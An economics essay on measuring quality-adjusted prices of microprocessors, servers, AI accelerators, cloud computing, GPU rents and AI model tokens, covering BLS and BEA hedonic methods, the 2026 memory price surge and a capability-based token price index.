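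To choose the other variables, BLS used cross-validation. It split the chips into ten groups, estimated the model on nine, predicted the prices in the tenth, and repeated this with each group held out in turn. It ran this procedure 500 times for each model size, with different random splits, and chose the model with the lowest average error. A model with too many variables predicts held-out prices poorly because it fits quirks of the chips used to estimate it.

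In a trial on data from early 2009 to late 2017, this method showed prices falling by an average of about 11% a year. A different way of selecting variables gave nearly the same result, although the two methods led to identical models in only 16 of the 34 pairs of quarters. BLS then recalculated the official microprocessor index with the new estimates for desktop chips. The recalculated index fell 39% from January 2009 to March 2015, compared with 31% for the official index. BLS stopped publishing the official index in March 2015 because it no longer met publication standards. BLS concluded that the official index had probably understated the fall, but not dramatically. The trial left notebook and server chips unadjusted, so the full correction would probably have been larger.

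The new method entered the official statistics with the January 2018 data for desktop chips, and notebook and server chips followed with the July 2018 data. The first estimated changes from one quarter to the next were +0.71% for desktop chips (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*, 2018), −3.12% for notebook chips (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Notebook Microprocessors*, 2018) and exactly zero for server chips (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*, 2018).

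BLS includes a performance benchmark in every model, regardless of the cross-validation results, because a benchmark can pick up improvements that the listed characteristics miss. But the benchmark's coefficient is often negative, which means that a higher score counts as lower quality, other things equal. In the 2009–2017 trial, the coefficient on PassMark was negative in 18 of the 34 pairs of quarters, and statistically significant in five of those. It was also negative in the first notebook model, which estimated ten coefficients from 43 observations. Including a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the index captures better performance.

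The server model looks better in this respect. It uses SPEC's rate score, which suits machines that run many tasks at once. In the first estimate, a 1% higher score went with a 1.4% higher price. The bias correction that BLS added in 2024 changed the calculation for all three kinds of chip but not the quality variables.

### How much the formula matters

In their 2025 *Business Economics* study of static pricing, Adams and Sawyer kept the quality variables fixed and compared formulas. They drew small samples from a simulated market. To build that market, they divided Intel's desktop chips in a given pair of quarters into those leaving, arriving and staying, and modelled each group's prices and characteristics separately. Chips that stayed on sale never changed price.

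They did this for four pairs of quarters. On the actual data, the matched-model index showed no change or almost none, while the hedonic indexes all fell:

| Quarters | Time dummy | Time dummy with entry and exit indicators | Imputation | Imputation with entry and exit indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 Q3–Q4 | −3.9% | −4.1% | −3.5% | −3.6% |
| 2014 Q2–Q3 | −1.1% | −1.1% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| 2015 Q3–Q4 | −1.6% | −1.9% | −1.6% | −1.9% |
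| 2017 Q3–Q4 | −1.7% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −1.9% |

If the entry and exit indicators capture quality that the recorded characteristics miss, the simple time-dummy index is biased and understates the fall in prices. Even so, it was the most accurate of the four hedonic indexes in small samples, whichever of the four Adams and Sawyer treated as correct. With the 2017 data, adding the indicators improved accuracy only in samples of more than about 500 observations, and the actual sample had 183.

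The noise matters when prices are changing slowly. For the 2014 quarters, assuming no price change came closer to the correct answer than any of the hedonic indexes in three out of four comparisons. A single quarter's figure for microprocessors is therefore a poor guide to the trend. The regression's standard errors overstate the noise because they treat the two quarters' prices as independent, when most chips appear in both quarters at the same price. The standard error for that first desktop estimate of +0.71% was 6 points. For the 2017 data it was 3.6 points, but estimates from the simulated samples were typically off by about 1.1 points.

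Adams and Sawyer chose quarters in which at least five chips arrived and five left, so multiplying these figures by four would exaggerate the annual fall. Their study also can't settle the earlier dispute, because it used the same eight quality variables in every formula. Changing the formula moved the result by at most 0.6 points in a quarter, while changing the quality variables had moved it by 36 points a year.

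### A test for hedonic indexes

A useful test of any hedonic index is to replace the benchmark with another reasonable one, or add or remove characteristics, and see how much the estimated price change differs. If it differs a lot, the range of estimates is a better guide to the uncertainty than the standard error of any one regression, because the standard error is calculated as if the model had the right variables.

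In about four in five of the 512 BLS regressions, microprocessor prices fell faster between 2009 and 2013 than the official index did. The official index therefore probably understated the fall, but the understatement could be a few percentage points a year or more than 20.

A robustness test can be too easy to pass if it varies only some of the choices behind a price index. When BLS ran all 128 combinations of its other variables with PassMark always included, on quarterly data for 2009–2017, the results ranged only from about −9% to −17% a year. That is reassuring about the choice of those variables, but every model used the same benchmark, price list and rule about which chips to include. Byrne and colleagues got a very different answer by changing the price sample alone. Market conditions can matter too, as Gorodnichenko found in a study of processor prices on a price-comparison website,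 where ignoring factors such as the number of sellers can understate the fall in prices.

Most readers can't rerun the regressions, but they can look at the published coefficients. A negative coefficient on the performance benchmark may mean that the index isn't counting better performance as better quality. A large positive one, in a model with few other variables, suggests that the coefficient includes the effect of features the model leaves out. Readers can also compare the index with how much more performance a fixed sum buys each year, for example by using the PassMark scores of chips costing $200 to $299. That comparison also depends on the benchmark, so it is worth repeating with another, particularly for AI accelerators, whose performance varies greatly with the task.

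## Pricing servers and AI accelerators

The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts a server bought for a data centre as investment, but it treats all semiconductors as inputs, including the processor that the server maker puts inside. Progress in chips therefore shows up in real investment in computers only if the price indices for finished machines capture it, however well BLS measures chip prices.

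### How the official price of a server is made

BLS tracks the prices of American-made servers with a producer price index for "host computers, multiusers", which covers mainframes, mid-sized systems, Unix machines and PC servers. An AI server assembled in Texas falls in the same category as a server that handles a small firm's email, although it may cost dozens of times as much.

When a maker changes a server's specification, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) can value the change with a regression, as it does for desktops. The server model in its *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) valued each extra gigahertz of a quad-core processor's clock speed at $583, and each extra gigatransfer per second on the link between the processor and the rest of the machine at $320. If a maker raises the clock speed of a $5,000 quad-core server from 2.4 to 2.8 gigahertz and the link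 speed from 5.86 to 6.4 gigatransfers per second without changing the price, the improvement is worth $406 and the quality-adjusted price falls 8.1%.

As with desktops, BLS took the data for these regressions mostly from manufacturers' websites. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, an older BLS account, describes one model for small and mid-sized servers and another for large computers, both updated every three or six months. It mentions a sample of 37 computer models, far too few to support a regression.

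This approach works less well for AI servers. Their makers usually quote a price to each customer, so there may be no online prices to collect. BLS can use a regression to value an accelerator only if the regression includes accelerators as a variable. Otherwise, it has to rely on what the maker says the change cost.

Valuing a quality improvement by what it costs the maker is a problem when the improvement comes from a part the maker buys. Suppose a server sells for $250,000, and the next version, with new accelerators, sells for $330,000. The maker tells BLS that the new accelerators cost it $70,000 more. BLS subtracts the $70,000 and records a price rise of 4%. If the new machine does three times as much work, the price of a given amount of work has fallen 56%. The $70,000 also depends on what the chip designer charges. A designer with little competition can charge more without making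 the chip any better, and the method would count that extra margin as quality.

BLS publishes more than 10,000 producer price indices a month from about 44,000 price quotations. One quotation can feed several indices, but a narrow index, such as one for a single category of computer, may still be based on the prices of only a few machines.

The producer price index also leaves out imports, so BEA uses BLS import price indices for foreign-made machines. Because only one of these covers computers, BEA adjusts spending on imported AI servers with an average that includes laptops.

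BEA has priced domestic and imported computers separately since 1991, when it began publishing its own import price index. According to Strassner and Wasshausen, it added a variable for imported models to its regressions for mainframes and printers, so that an imported machine could differ in price from a domestic one with the same characteristics. For imported personal computers, it used a matched-model index.

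Suppose firms buy $100 billion of computers, $30 billion made in America and $70 billion imported. If the producer price index is flat and the import index rises 10%, the combined price rises about 7%. If the import index had instead fallen 20% because it fully captured better performance, the combined price would have fallen about 15%, and real investment would be about 25% higher than in the first case for the same spending. Because most of the spending is on imports, an error in the import index distorts measured investment more than an error of the same size in the domestic index.

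BEA publishes the result as an index and as percentage changes. It doesn't publish chained-dollar levels for computers, because their prices and quantities change too much for the levels to mean anything.

The switches and cables that connect AI servers count as communications equipment, which has its own deflators. BEA uses Federal Reserve indices for networking equipment in its annual estimates but a producer price index in its current-quarter estimates, so the measured price can change when the annual estimates are published. Improved indices that BEA introduced in 2018 raised the measured average price decline for communications equipment between 2002 and 2017 from 4.9% to 8.6% a year.

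### Whether any official index covers GPUs

BEA's list of computer deflators has no index for data-centre GPUs. BLS applies its hedonic method for processors to desktop, notebook and server microprocessors, and its notice on the method doesn't mention GPUs. Some GPUs may be in the samples for broader semiconductor indices, but readers can't separate them out, and those indices don't feed into the investment deflator.

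Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* notes that no comprehensive price index exists for the goods and services that AI investment buys. The site instead adjusts its figures with the Consumer Price Index, which accounts for changes in the money's general purchasing power but doesn't measure how much computing it bought.

Official price indexes cover accelerators only as part of the machines that contain them, so the server index is the main evidence on the prices of American-made AI servers.

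### Twenty years of the server index

The index's value of 100 for February 2023 has no special meaning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rebasing of Selected Producer Price Indexes* (2023) explains that BLS rebased 15 computer-related indices with the July 2023 data. An index qualifies if it has fallen below 25 and is unlikely to recover, or if it belongs to a group being rebased. At very low levels, rounding hides real changes. For example, if an index stands at 20 and BLS publishes one decimal place, a 0.2% price change may not appear.

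FRED carries the series back to December 2004:

| Period | Index at start and end | Average annual change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 – December 2009 | 355.8 → 135.2 | −17.6% |
| December 2009 – December 2019 | 135.2 → 83.6 | −4.7% |
| December 2019 – December 2020 | 83.6 → 80.5 | −3.7% |
| December 2020 – July 2022 | 80.5 → 103.0 | +16.9% |
| July 2022 – October 2025 | 103.0 → 99.8 | −1.0% |
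| October 2025 – May 2026 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 0 |

The measured price of a server fell by almost two-thirds in five years, then by a little more than a third over the next ten. The decline slowed at about the same time as the decline in microprocessor prices, when Intel was giving up regular price cuts on its older chips, but the timing alone doesn't show that one slowdown caused the other.

The index then rose 28% in the 19 months to July 2022, during the pandemic chip shortage, so it can reflect scarcity. It has stayed well above its 2020 low since. If the index is right, a server of the same quality cost about 24% more in May 2026 than in December 2020, even though two or three new generations of processors and accelerators had come out in between.

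### Eight months at 99.761

The index stood at 99.761 every month from October 2025 to May 2026. It was also flat from July to December 2017, at 99.4, but the figures for that period have only one decimal place, which could hide small movements. The figures have had three decimal places since July 2021. Four of the 50 monthly changes from then to September 2025 were zero. The index fell slightly in October 2025, and the next seven monthly changes were all zero.

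Makers may actually have kept the prices of the sampled machines unchanged. Some may have failed to report, and BLS had to estimate their prices. Or BLS may have repeated the last price it had. The series has no note explaining the run, and the other evidence is mixed.

The run began in October, when a lapse in federal funding delayed price collection. According to a notice reproduced by the derivatives exchange CME Group, BLS collected October's prices late and planned to publish them with November's in mid-January. But Wichita Liberty's *Producer Price Indexes — November 2025*, a summary of that release, reports normal response rates and no change in methods. That summary covers the producer price programme as a whole, so servers could have been an exception. The delay also can't easily explain why the index was still at 99.761 in May.

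Late reports don't seem to have changed the figures for October to December either. BLS normally revises each month's index once, four months after publishing it, to include such reports, but FRED showed the same figures in June 2026 as at the end of January.

When a firm doesn't report, BLS generally assumes that its price moved like the average of the other prices in the same group. If BLS followed that rule here, missing reports would produce a zero only if the reports it received showed no change. A small sample makes this more plausible, since it would take only a few makers with fixed price lists.

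BLS sometimes leaves a month blank when it has no figure it can publish. The FRED table for the commodity version of the server index, which is nearly identical to the industry version, is blank for five months of 2018 but has values for every month from October 2025 to January 2026. BLS therefore considered the later figures fit to publish, though we can't tell from this how many reports they were based on.

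Related indices also stay flat for months and then jump. FRED's index for single-user computers was unchanged from December 2025 to February 2026. The index for secondary products of peripheral makers stayed at 62.948 from October to January and rose 7.5% in February (FRED). The desktop index rose 19% in July 2026 and then stayed at its new level until October. These jumps could occur because firms change prices only once or twice a year, or because they report only occasionally.

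The run could reflect real price stability in a small sample, and no document shows that BLS carried old values forward. Either way, the index contained no new information about server prices for eight months, while the cost of the parts was climbing quickly.

### The 2026 rise in memory prices

The semiconductor index had moved little for years, even when chip shortages were in the news. It then rose 19%, from 61.6 in January 2026 to 73.1 in May, according to The FRED Blog's *AI investment and semiconductor prices*. The post suggests that data-centre spending went first to land, buildings, cooling and power, and reached chip makers later, when firms had used up spare inventories and were equipping the buildings.

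O'Trakoun (2026) reported in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that the semiconductor index was 26.0% higher in April than a year before, the largest rise since the series began in 1984. The index for computers and peripheral equipment was up 7.8% in February, also a record, but the server index rose only 0.7% over the year to February.

Memory was the most extreme case. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main working memory of computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). So revenue per unit shipped was about four and a half times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

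Memory prices kept rising through the second half of the year. Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) reported in July that suppliers had signalled contract price increases of around 30% for the third quarter, and more for server memory. The research firm TrendForce expected fourth-quarter rises of 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for flash storage, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Price growth slowed even though supply was not catching up. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reported that industry sources expected shipments from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters.

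BEA's computer index rose 1.6% between the first and last quarters of 2025, then went from 104.3 to 107.8 in a single quarter in early 2026 (FRED), or about 14% at an annual rate. Very little of that jump can have come from computers made in the United States, because the index for all domestically produced computers, including servers, was 100.250 in December and 100.265 in March and April (FRED). The jump must have come mainly from storage devices, other peripherals and imports.

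If memory makes up 30% of what a server costs to build and its price triples, the cost of the server rises 60%. Makers can absorb some of this increase, but they seem to have passed on a lot of it. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported in November that makers were raising prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts, and that the shortage had tripled the cost of memory-heavy servers without accelerators.

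Price changes are hard to date when sellers raise prices after a contract is signed. A maker that reports its contract price to BLS reports no change until it renegotiates, and then reports the whole increase at once. The index stays flat for months and then jumps, while a customer who ordered in spring and paid 45% more in autumn may see the increase as part of a single purchase.

Out-of-date regression coefficients exaggerate the fall in a price index when component prices are dropping, but during a shortage they can understate a price increase. Suppose a maker keeps a server's price at $10,000 but halves its memory from 512 to 256 gigabytes. If a regression from before the shortage values a gigabyte at $4, BLS would treat the missing memory as worth $1,024 and record a price rise of about 10%. If a gigabyte now costs $12, the missing memory is worth $3,072 and the true rise is about 31%.

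Official US sources also cover memory least well, because most of it comes from abroad. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest using Korean export prices instead, since Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM and most of the high-bandwidth memory used with accelerators.

### What accelerator price-performance adds

Soto and colleagues also plot the cost of leading GPUs per trillion operations per second and per gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Both costs have fallen steeply with each newer release.

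Price-performance is computing capacity per dollar, so a price index for capacity is its inverse. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that operations per second per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, which implies that the price of capacity fell 24% a year. At that pace, an index that stood at 100 in February 2023 would have been about 41 in May 2026, when the server index was at 99.8. A firm that spent the same sum on servers in both months would have bought about two and a half times as much computing in May 2026 by the GPU measure, but about the same amount by the server index.

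This comparison overstates the gap because a server's price also covers processors, memory, power supplies and assembly, and many servers contain no accelerator. Epoch AI's series also isn't a price index, since it records each chip's price only at release, which leaves out the effects of later shortages and discounts, and weights all chips equally regardless of how many were sold.

Such a series may also differ from an official index in whether it adjusts for inflation. Our World in Data adjusts GPU prices for consumer price inflation, which makes the improvement look faster than it was in ordinary dollars. If operations per dollar rise 30% in a year of 3% inflation, they rise 34% per inflation-adjusted dollar. Producer and import price indices use ordinary dollars, so 30% is the right figure to compare with them.

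### Two generations of one server

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, rarely publishes prices for its data-centre products, but it did announce list prices for two generations of a complete server with eight accelerators. The DGX-1 with V100 chips cost $149,000 in May 2017, and the DGX A100 cost $199,000 in May 2020, 34% more.

Dividing the price ratio, 1.336, by the improvement in performance adjusts it for quality. The specifications below and the speed test both come from Nvidia. The test measured how many text sequences per second each machine processed while training BERT, a language model.

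| Measure of quality | DGX-1 (V100) | DGX A100 | Improvement | Quality-adjusted price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations, 32-bit (trillion per second) | 126 | 156 | 1.24× | +8% |
| Peak operations, 16-bit (trillion per second) | 1,000 | 2,496 | 2.5× | −46% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 7.2 | 12.4 | 1.7× | −23% |
| BERT training (sequences per second) | 216 | 1,289 | 6.0× | −78% |

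A firm that spent the same amount in 2017 and 2020 bought about 7% less computing in 2020 according to the top row, but four and a half times as much according to the bottom row.

Much of the spread comes from number formats. Numbers stored in 32 bits are more precise, but 16-bit numbers are quicker to process. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision well, and chip designers have put most of their effort into 16-bit arithmetic, so it became two and a half times as fast while 32-bit arithmetic barely improved.

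The BERT test shows a bigger gain than any row above it because Nvidia ran the older machine in its slower 32-bit mode. The A100 automatically handles most of a 32-bit program in a less precise format that is about ten times as fast as the V100's 32-bit arithmetic. The program ran only six times as fast because it also has to move data and do other work. Many V100 owners had already switched to 16-bit arithmetic. If that doubled their speed, and the new machine's speed stayed the same, the new machine would be about three times as fast as theirs and the price decline would be 55%.

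Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text. For every new word or part of a word, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and the arithmetic units are often idle until they arrive. Operators can share each read among many users by serving them at once, but a firm that bought these machines mainly to generate text probably gained less than the peak figures suggest, and less than a firm that trained models.

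The rows differ partly because buyers use the hardware for different work. An accelerator index would need data on how much of the hardware goes into each kind of work, and that mix changes. In 2020 few firms ran large language models for the public, but today that is one of the main uses of these machines. Measured throughput also depends on the software, which keeps improving after the sale, so testing the same two machines a year later could give a different ratio.

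Statistical agencies' usual methods would give still other answers. A direct comparison of the two boxes shows a price rise of 34%. Overlap pricing shows no change if the DGX-1 was still on sale at $149,000 when its successor arrived. If the maker said the new parts added $30,000 to its costs, the resource-cost method would give a rise of 13%, because (199 − 30) ÷ 149 is 1.13.

The official server index fell 13% between May 2017 and May 2020. It covers all kinds of server, and there is no reason to expect ordinary machines to have improved as fast as these two. Still, 16-bit peak operations, memory bandwidth and BERT training all imply that the price of AI computing fell faster, by 8% to 39% a year, compared with about 4.5% for the index.

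### Racks, private deals and chips without a price

Makers used to sell accelerators mainly in servers of eight. Nvidia now also sells whole racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled system that connects 72 GPUs and 36 processors with fast links. No earlier machine is quite comparable, so a matched-model index can't compare its price with a predecessor's, and the maker has to say how much of the price is due to each addition.

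Integrated racks also move spending between deflators. A firm that buys its servers and switches separately records the switches as communications equipment, whose measured price has fallen steadily. If the networking comes inside the rack, the same spending is counted under computers. Spending on cooling can move as well, because BEA counts equipment that is an integral part of a building as structures. Suppose a $3 million rack contains $400,000 of networking that firms used to buy separately. If the networking deflator falls 8% a year and the computer deflator is flat, the change in packaging lowers measured real investment by about $35,000 a year, even though firms install the same equipment.

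The largest cloud companies order enough to negotiate private deals, in which a chip maker may offer a lower price, earlier delivery or a share of scarce supply. BLS asks sellers for the price they actually receive, and it can track price changes within a contract well. But when sales shift from small customers who pay full price to a few large ones who pay less, the average price falls while the index stays flat, because the price in each contract hasn't changed.

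Prices between parts of the same company are even less reliable. A firm that designs servers in the United States and assembles them abroad may import them from its own subsidiary. The value on the customs form is then a transfer price, which the firm may set partly for tax reasons. If the firm changes its accounting, the recorded import price can change even though outside buyers pay the same. The transfer price can affect the recorded value of imports and, if it enters the price index sample, the index that BEA uses to adjust that value for price changes.

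Some accelerators never have a sale price. Google designs tensor processing units, and Amazon designs Trainium chips, largely for their own data centres. Both rent out computing on these chips, so there is a rental price. BEA treats equipment that a firm makes for itself as investment, but the value it records is probably closer to the cost of manufacture than to the price a similar chip would sell for.

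Suppose a cloud company switches from buying $30,000 accelerators to using its own chips, which do the same work and cost it $10,000 each. It installs the same computing capacity for a third of the money. If the deflator tracks only accelerators sold on the market, and their price hasn't changed, measured real investment falls by two-thirds. The lower cost doesn't appear in any price index because the cheaper chip is never sold.

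BEA has faced the same difficulty with software that firms write for themselves. Strassner and Wasshausen describe how it once measured the price of such software from programmers' pay and other costs, assuming that programmers never became more productive. In 2003 it gave a quarter of the weight to the price of packaged software, and in 2018 it added an explicit allowance for productivity. The 2018 changes turned a measured price rise of 1.0% a year between 1997 and 2017 into a fall of 0.1% a year.

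BEA had also tried to measure what the software did, using a database of more than 8,000 projects and a standard count of each program's functions. Early results showed prices falling 10% to 25% a year, while the index BEA was using rose about 1%. BEA decided not to use the estimates because they varied too much from year to year and from one model to another. An index for custom chips would need the same kind of data on cost and performance, but only the companies that design the chips have most of that data.

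## Pricing rented computing: cloud services and AI models

Firms rent virtual machines and GPUs by the hour, and they pay for AI models by the amount of text the models process and generate. Even the accelerators that cloud companies design but never sell have a rental price. Providers post many of these prices online, but it is hard to tell how much computing a dollar of rent buys, and BLS does less to adjust these prices for quality than it does for server prices.

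### What the hosting index measures

The closest official measure of cloud prices is the PPI for hosting and other computing infrastructure. It is part of a wider index for data processing and hosting, which also covers business process management and data management. Software that customers use over the internet is classified under software publishing instead. The basic cloud service is a virtual machine, a share of a server that the customer uses like a blank computer with its own processor capacity, memory and storage.

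Providers report hourly rates, average rates or an estimated flat fee for the amount they expect a large customer to use in a month. Actual use varies so much that the value of these contracts almost never stays the same from one month to the next.

When a provider changes a service, BLS usually imputes the price change from the average for similar services. In November 2017 Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, introduced a generation of virtual machines that it said performed 14% better than the previous one at the same price. If the prices of similar services didn't change that month, imputation gives a price change of zero. Adjusting for the performance gain gives a 12% fall (1 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.877).

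According to FRED, the hosting index stood at 122.6 in December 2025 (December 2006 = 100), an average rise of 1.1% a year. Unlike the server index, it moves from month to month. It fell from 124.8 in August 2025 to 121.3 in November, then rose 1% in December. Cloud providers seldom change their list prices, so these movements probably come from average rates and large contracts, which shift with what customers use.

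The wider index has also risen, by an average of 1.9% a year since the pandemic, a percentage point faster than before, according to the Federal Reserve note *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026). In FRED data, it fell from 123.8 in January 2026 to 122.7 in April (December 2000 = 100).

### Amazon's prices, 2009–2016

*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) uses archived web pages to recover Amazon's posted cloud prices from the first quarter of 2009 onward. It covers virtual machines in 55 configurations, database software that runs on a rented machine, and storage.

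For compute and databases they ran a time-dummy regression on each pair of neighbouring quarters. The compute regressions controlled for memory, disk space, operating system, region and Amazon's own measure of processor power. Storage needed only a matched-model index, because a terabyte in 2016 holds as much as a terabyte in 2009. They report these average annual changes:

| Product | Whole period | To the end of 2013 | 2014–2016 |
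|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | −6.9% | −5.1% | −10.5% |
| Database (from 2010) | −11.6% | −3.3% | −22.6% |
| Storage | −17.3% | −12.1% | −25.1% |

(The index levels printed in the same study imply somewhat faster falls over the whole period, of about 9% a year for compute and 14% for databases.)

Compute prices did not change in most quarters. About two-thirds of the total fall came in two quarters, with drops of 28% in early 2014 and 13% in early 2016. In early 2014 Amazon replaced most of its old machine types with much better ones at roughly comparable prices. A matched-model index would have missed that improvement. Microsoft began posting its cloud prices at about the same time, and Google did so later that year, so Byrne and colleagues suspect Amazon was responding to competition.

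Suppose a statistician deflates spending on virtual machines with an index that rises 0.9% a year, as the wider hosting index did before the pandemic. The estimated real quantity at the end of 2016 would then be less than half of what the compute index implies.

The compute index also has weaknesses. It uses "on-demand" prices, which customers pay when they make no commitment. Amazon charged less to customers who paid in advance, bid for spare capacity or bought in bulk, so the index misses the faster fall in costs for firms that were moving to these cheaper terms. The regressions are unweighted because Amazon doesn't publish sales by product. Customers who stayed on the old machines after early 2014 also got less of the 28% fall than those who switched.

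### The model BLS tried out

In 2023 BLS economists published a trial of a time-dummy model for cloud services. They collected the hourly prices that Amazon, Microsoft and Google posted from the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019, and compared each quarter with the next.

Processor quality was difficult to account for because each provider uses only a few kinds of processor, which leaves a regression little variation, and because a customer rents only part of a chip. A virtual processor corresponds to one thread, a stream of instructions that the chip can handle alongside others. If a customer rented two of a chip's ten threads, the economists assigned the machine a fifth of the chip's on-chip memory and power rating.

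Amazon published a performance score for its machines, the same one Byrne and colleagues had used, but Microsoft and Google had nothing comparable. The economists therefore ran the Amazon regressions both with the score and with chip characteristics, to see whether characteristics could take its place. In six of the eight comparisons between quarters, every version showed exactly zero price change. The other two gave these results, converted from the time-dummy coefficients:

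| Measure of processor quality | Q4 2017 to Q1 2018 | Q3 to Q4 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's performance score | −2.9% | +6.9% |
| Chip characteristics with base speed | −3.5% | +7.3% |
| Chip characteristics with top speed | −4.1% | +8.7% |

The versions agree fairly well, and the economists concluded that chip characteristics could replace the score, which Amazon had stopped publishing by 2021. But the margins of error are about as large as the changes, and no estimate in the table differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

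The rise in late 2018 is also suspect. The performance score has a negative coefficient in that regression, as benchmarks often did in the microprocessor models. If the new machines were more powerful, the regression would count part of their improvement as a price increase. The BLS economists noted the odd signs and argued that the time dummy is what matters, but for microprocessors the choice of quality variables strongly affected the time dummy.

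Google changed neither its products nor its prices until the last quarter, when it changed the speed of some processors. The estimated effect was about a tenth of a percent. Microsoft's prices moved slightly in six of the eight comparisons. Over the two years, they rose a total of about 3% in the version that uses base speed and about 8% in the version that uses top speed.

In these results, prices were flat or rising slightly just after a period in which Amazon's had been falling by 10% a year. Competition may have eased. Two years may also be too short a period to judge by, since the compute index for 2009–2016 also looks flat over many two-year stretches.

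BLS does not appear to have put the model into use. The only entry for it in BLS's *PPI Research* list, last modified in January 2025, is the 2023 article. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, still described it in November as an exploration that BLS might implement. BLS already uses a hedonic model for one service, broadband, in the PPI, so it has no objection in principle to using one for a service. A production version for the cloud could use the confidential prices that providers report, which include discounts missing from posted prices.

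### What GPU rents can tell

GPU rents have fallen and risen again within two years. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), citing the data company Silicon Data, reports that a rental index for Nvidia's H100, long a standard data-centre GPU, fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Rents rose in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% increase for the H100 and linked it to soaring demand for AI models, including coding assistants.

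An hour on an H100 buys the same hardware from one year to the next, so an index of H100 rents needs no quality adjustment. The index is still hard to interpret because newer chips push the rent down by making the H100 less attractive, while scarcity pushes it up.

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.00 an hour. Over the next year, new chips that do the same work for 30% less would on their own lower its rent to $1.40. But demand also exceeds supply, which raises all GPU rents by 40%, so the H100 ends the year at $1.96. A deflator should record this 2% fall, because customers pay 2% less for the same computing. The fall is a poor measure of technical progress or of the shortage, because the rent would have changed almost as little in a year with no new chips and no shortage.

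Owners' expectations also affect rents. Besides running costs, an owner has to recover the interest on the purchase price and the chip's loss of value. For a $30,000 chip with 8% interest and a 25% annual loss of value, these two come to $9,900 a year, or $1.41 an hour if customers rent the chip for 7,000 hours. If the owner instead expects better chips to cut its value by 40%, the figure is $2.06. Faster progress can therefore raise the rent an owner needs from a new chip this year, even though it will lower that chip's rent later.

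Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median posted rent rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released between 2020 and 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. This looks like scarcity of new chips and ageing of old ones, but each median covers whatever providers list that month. The listings probably differed in more than age, since the oldest group rented for more than the middle one in October 2024.

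The newest group also includes Nvidia's B200, which reached the rental market only in September 2025, according to the technology investor Tunguz. The rise from $2.12 to $5.45 therefore compares different chips. The B200 cost more to rent than the older H200 at launch, but the gap shrank to 28 cents an hour by November 2025 as supply increased. In the second quarter of 2026 the gap was back near its launch level, at $1.80 an hour.

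Overlap pricing would treat that gap as the difference in quality between the two chips. A statistician who switched from the H200 to the B200 in November 2025 would have recorded almost no improvement in quality, while one who switched six months later would have recorded a large one, although neither chip had changed.

Private indices deal with some of these problems. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes separate hourly indices for the H100, the A100 and the B200. They combine posted prices with surveys of contract prices and use weights designed to keep the index from jumping when the set of listings changes. Each index follows one chip, so none shows how much a customer saves by moving to the next generation.

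### Paying for AI models by the token

Most firms that build products on AI models pay for tokens rather than renting machines or chips. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one, and providers quote prices per million tokens. The firms' software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API).

Token prices resemble microprocessor prices after Intel stopped cutting them. A model's price rarely changes once it is on sale, and a better model often launches at close to the price of the model it surpasses. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. The prices are for text and code, and combine input (the text a model reads) and output (the text it writes) in a ratio of three to one.

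The capability scale needed more work. No benchmark covers every model, and older benchmarks stop separating strong models once most of them score near the top. Zhu borrowed a method from educational testing, which compares pupils who sat different exams, and fitted it to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks:

log(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here s is a model's score as a share of the maximum, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Zhu fixed a at 1 and d at 0. On that test alone, a score of 50% corresponds to a capability of 0, and 73% to a capability of 1. Zhu used ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models as anchors to put the generations on one scale.

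Zhu then ran time-dummy regressions of price on capability over overlapping 13-month windows.

From January 2025 to July 2026 the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Matched-model indices fell by 7%.

The two components of the hedonic estimate explain the difference. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, so a typical model became slightly more expensive. The models also became much more capable, and this gain was worth 0.58 a year at the premium customers paid for capability. The quality-adjusted change is therefore 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

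New models caused the decline, which came in a few steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025. Zhu attributes 34% of the February movement to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 43% of the September movement to GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. In the three months with the largest movements, models already on sale changed the log index by at most 0.002.

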